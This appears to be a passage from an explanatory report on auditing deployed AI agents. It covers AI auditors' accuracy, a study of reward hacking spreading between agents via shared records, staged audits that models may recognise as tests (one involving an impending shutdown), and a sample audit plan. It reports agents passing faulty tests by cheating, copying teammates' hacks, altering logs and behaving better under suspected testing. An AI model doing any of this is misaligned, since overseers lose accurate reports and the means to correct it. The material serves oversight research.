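An auditor can rerun a program and get a fairly clear answer. Much of what deployed models now produce, such as research plans and strategy memos, has no equivalent test, and AI auditors are much worse at auditing it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark contains 92 pairs in which a researcher was confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice on 60 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Other researchers agreed with that choice on an estimated 77 percent of pairs, or 83 percent on the 50 pairs where raters could be compared in the usual way.

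With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score, about 41 percent, isn't clearly worse than guessing.

Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the quality of the proposals. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs. An auditor can fairly easily correct both faults by showing each pair in both orders and leaving out whatever the work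 was supposed to respond to. More reasoning also raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48 to 60 percent, but it didn't help most of the other models tested.

An AI auditor that agrees with people 60 percent of the time adds almost nothing to human audits. If people would mark half of all reports as good and half as bad, 400 human audits combined with the AI's verdicts are worth only about 417 human audits alone, even when the verdicts are given the best weight. At 77 percent agreement, they would be worth about 565.

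The human judgments were unreliable too. Before any discussion, researchers agreed with their colleagues only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and counted only confident judgments. Some disagreements were about substance, and others came from misreading the proposal. A company that audits this kind of work should therefore have two people judge each item and then discuss it. But it can't keep only the confident judgments, because the items people are unsure about may differ from the rest, and the sample would then no longer represent the whole list.

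The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The objection is fair and limits what the benchmark shows about careful experts, but a busy human auditor may well spend ten minutes on a report.

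A high rank on general benchmarks doesn't guarantee that a model can do a professional's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. An AI auditor built on the same model as the agents it audits could also share their blind spots, which is a reason to use a different model.

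### Cheating that spreads between agents

The sampling calculations so far have mostly covered agents that work alone. Deployed agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output, so one can learn a hack from another's accepted work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. An honest agent therefore either failed a test or reported the fault. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

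When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where the system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The difference may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5.

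When an AI reviewer read the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. In another experiment, the record first showed a cheat as accepted, then added a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheater. This reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Most agents still cheated, but the drop shows that news of a penalty can change a deployed agent's behaviour within a single task, without retraining.

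Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 percent when it was already marked as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but these experiments did not test this.

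Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating can therefore cluster by task as well as by team.

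This clustering makes a sample from a few teams much less informative. Vaid doesn't report the correlation within a network, but the two rates allow a rough example. Suppose a company has 500 teams of agents that each file 100 reports. Cheating has taken hold in a tenth of the teams, where 44 percent of reports are false, compared with 2 percent in the other teams. The overall rate is 6.2 percent, and the correlation between two reports from the same team is about 0.27. The design effect gives the following results for 400 audits.

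| Teams drawn | Reports from each | Equivalent independent reports | Chance of missing every team where cheating has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 18 | 59% |
| 20 | 20 | 65 | 12% |
| 100 | 4 | 220 | Below 0.01% |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | Practically none |

An auditor who examines five teams thoroughly will usually see only the 2 percent rate and conclude there is little cheating. Sampling 400 different agents from only five teams wouldn't fix this, because agents that read the same record are likely to copy the same hack. The auditor has to spread the sample across groups that don't share information.

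Once an audit finds a false report, it makes sense to audit the agents that could have read it. These extra audits are targeted, so the auditor should leave them out of the estimate of the overall rate of false reports.

Vaid's method for counting cheats resembles the combination of AI and human audits above. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models read every flagged submission and a random 10 percent of the others, without being told which experiment each came from. The random sample was needed to find cheats that the program missed. Only 78 percent of the flags were correct in the first experiment, but after Vaid revised the program, more than 99 percent were.

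### Audits that look like tests

Developers also audit models by staging situations and watching what the models do. The results are misleading if a model detects the test and behaves better than it would in deployment.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses Petri, an AI agent that invents scenarios to test other models. Petri normally makes up the instructions, tools and code that the tested model sees, which can look artificial. The researchers gave Petri a library of real ones to copy or adapt. In five scenarios, Petri asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a program with an impossible test and told it not to change the tests.

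Researchers measured realism by showing an AI judge two transcripts, one from a staged audit and one from real use, and asking which was the test. The "realism win rate" is how often the judge chose wrongly, so 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Using real materials raised the average rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but the judge still recognized the staged audit about two thirds of the time.

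The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often the model hacked. This is mildly reassuring about earlier audits of this kind, but it doesn't show that realism is irrelevant. Each condition had 50 audits. If the model hacked in about half of them, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a real change of 10 or 15 points. Kissane and colleagues also point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is or isn't being tested.

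Sometimes the situation itself reveals that it is a test. In one scenario, the model learned that someone was about to shut it down and had a chance to prevent it. The win rate stayed near zero when the researchers used real materials alone. It rose to 15 percent when they rewrote the scenario in more detail, and to only 19.3 percent when they did both. The judge was also suspicious of unusual requests from real users. When the researchers gave real harmful requests to two Claude models, the models said they suspected a test in about 1 percent of cases.

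Sampling real work after the fact avoids part of this problem. The agent does the job for a real user, and the auditor decides later whether to examine it, so nothing in the job can reveal that it will be audited. Even a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test can't limit its good behavior to the sampled reports. The auditor has to keep whatever is needed to check each job, such as a copy of the files as the agent found them, even if the job is never sampled.

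A user may also have relied on the sampled work before anyone examines it. Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary work, so a random sample may not include any. Staged audits test those situations better, despite their poor realism, because the developer already knows the right answer and can run the audits as often as necessary before release.

A company can also compare the results of staged audits with those of audits of real work. If a model hacks in 1 percent of staged coding tasks but 4.5 percent of similar real ones, the staged tasks are probably too easy to recognize or missing the conditions that lead to hacking. Either way, the company shouldn't use the lower rate to decide how much freedom to give its agents.

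### A one-page audit plan

The plan below is for the company with 50,000 reports a quarter. The numbers are illustrative, and another company would choose its own based on the harm a false report does and the cost of an audit.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Population | Every task assigned during the quarter, including those with no report. Compare the list with the company's own count of tasks, and lock all records before the draw. |
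| Audit rate | The AI auditor reads everything. People audit 400 reports, drawn one by one from the full list and not team by team. People also approve any action that can't be undone before it takes effect. |
| Check | Rerun the work in a clean copy and compare it with logs that the agents can't edit. The human auditors don't see the AI's verdict first, and the team that runs the agents doesn't choose them. |
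| Threshold for normal use | If the upper limit of the 90 percent interval is below 2 percent false, pay in full and leave the agents' permissions alone. |
| Threshold for more evidence | If the interval includes 2 percent, audit another 400 reports and use a 95 percent interval for the combined sample. |
| Threshold for a penalty | If the lower limit is above 2 percent, withhold payment for that number of reports and suspend the kinds of task with the most false ones. |
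| Appeal | A second person reviews every finding without knowing the first verdict. The vendor then has 30 days to send evidence, and the company recalculates the estimate after any reversal. |
| Full review | Start one if an agent has altered a log or hidden what it did, if the same trick appears in unrelated teams, or if the AI auditor missed more than a third of the false reports that people found. |
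| After a change | Start a new sample when the vendor changes the model or its instructions. Don't carry over the old correction for the AI auditor. |

The company should set the 2 percent limit by applying the same check to similar work done by people. The second sample uses a stricter interval because sampling twice increases the chance of a misleading result.

The second review in the appeal row happens even if nobody requests it, because every mistaken finding in the sample represents 125 reports in the estimate. The vendor may not bother to dispute a finding that costs it $200, and the agent can't dispute one.

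A full review covers every report that the problem could have affected. This includes all of an agent's earlier work if it altered a log, and the work of every agent that could read a shared record if a hack appeared there. The company should keep these reports out of the next model's training data until the review ends.

In the worked example, the estimate is 4.5 percent and the lower limit is 3.1 percent, so the penalty applies. The company would withhold payment for about 1,540 reports, or $308,000 at $200 each. The 400 human audits, at $50 each, would cost $20,000, not including the second reviews and the AI auditor's computing time.
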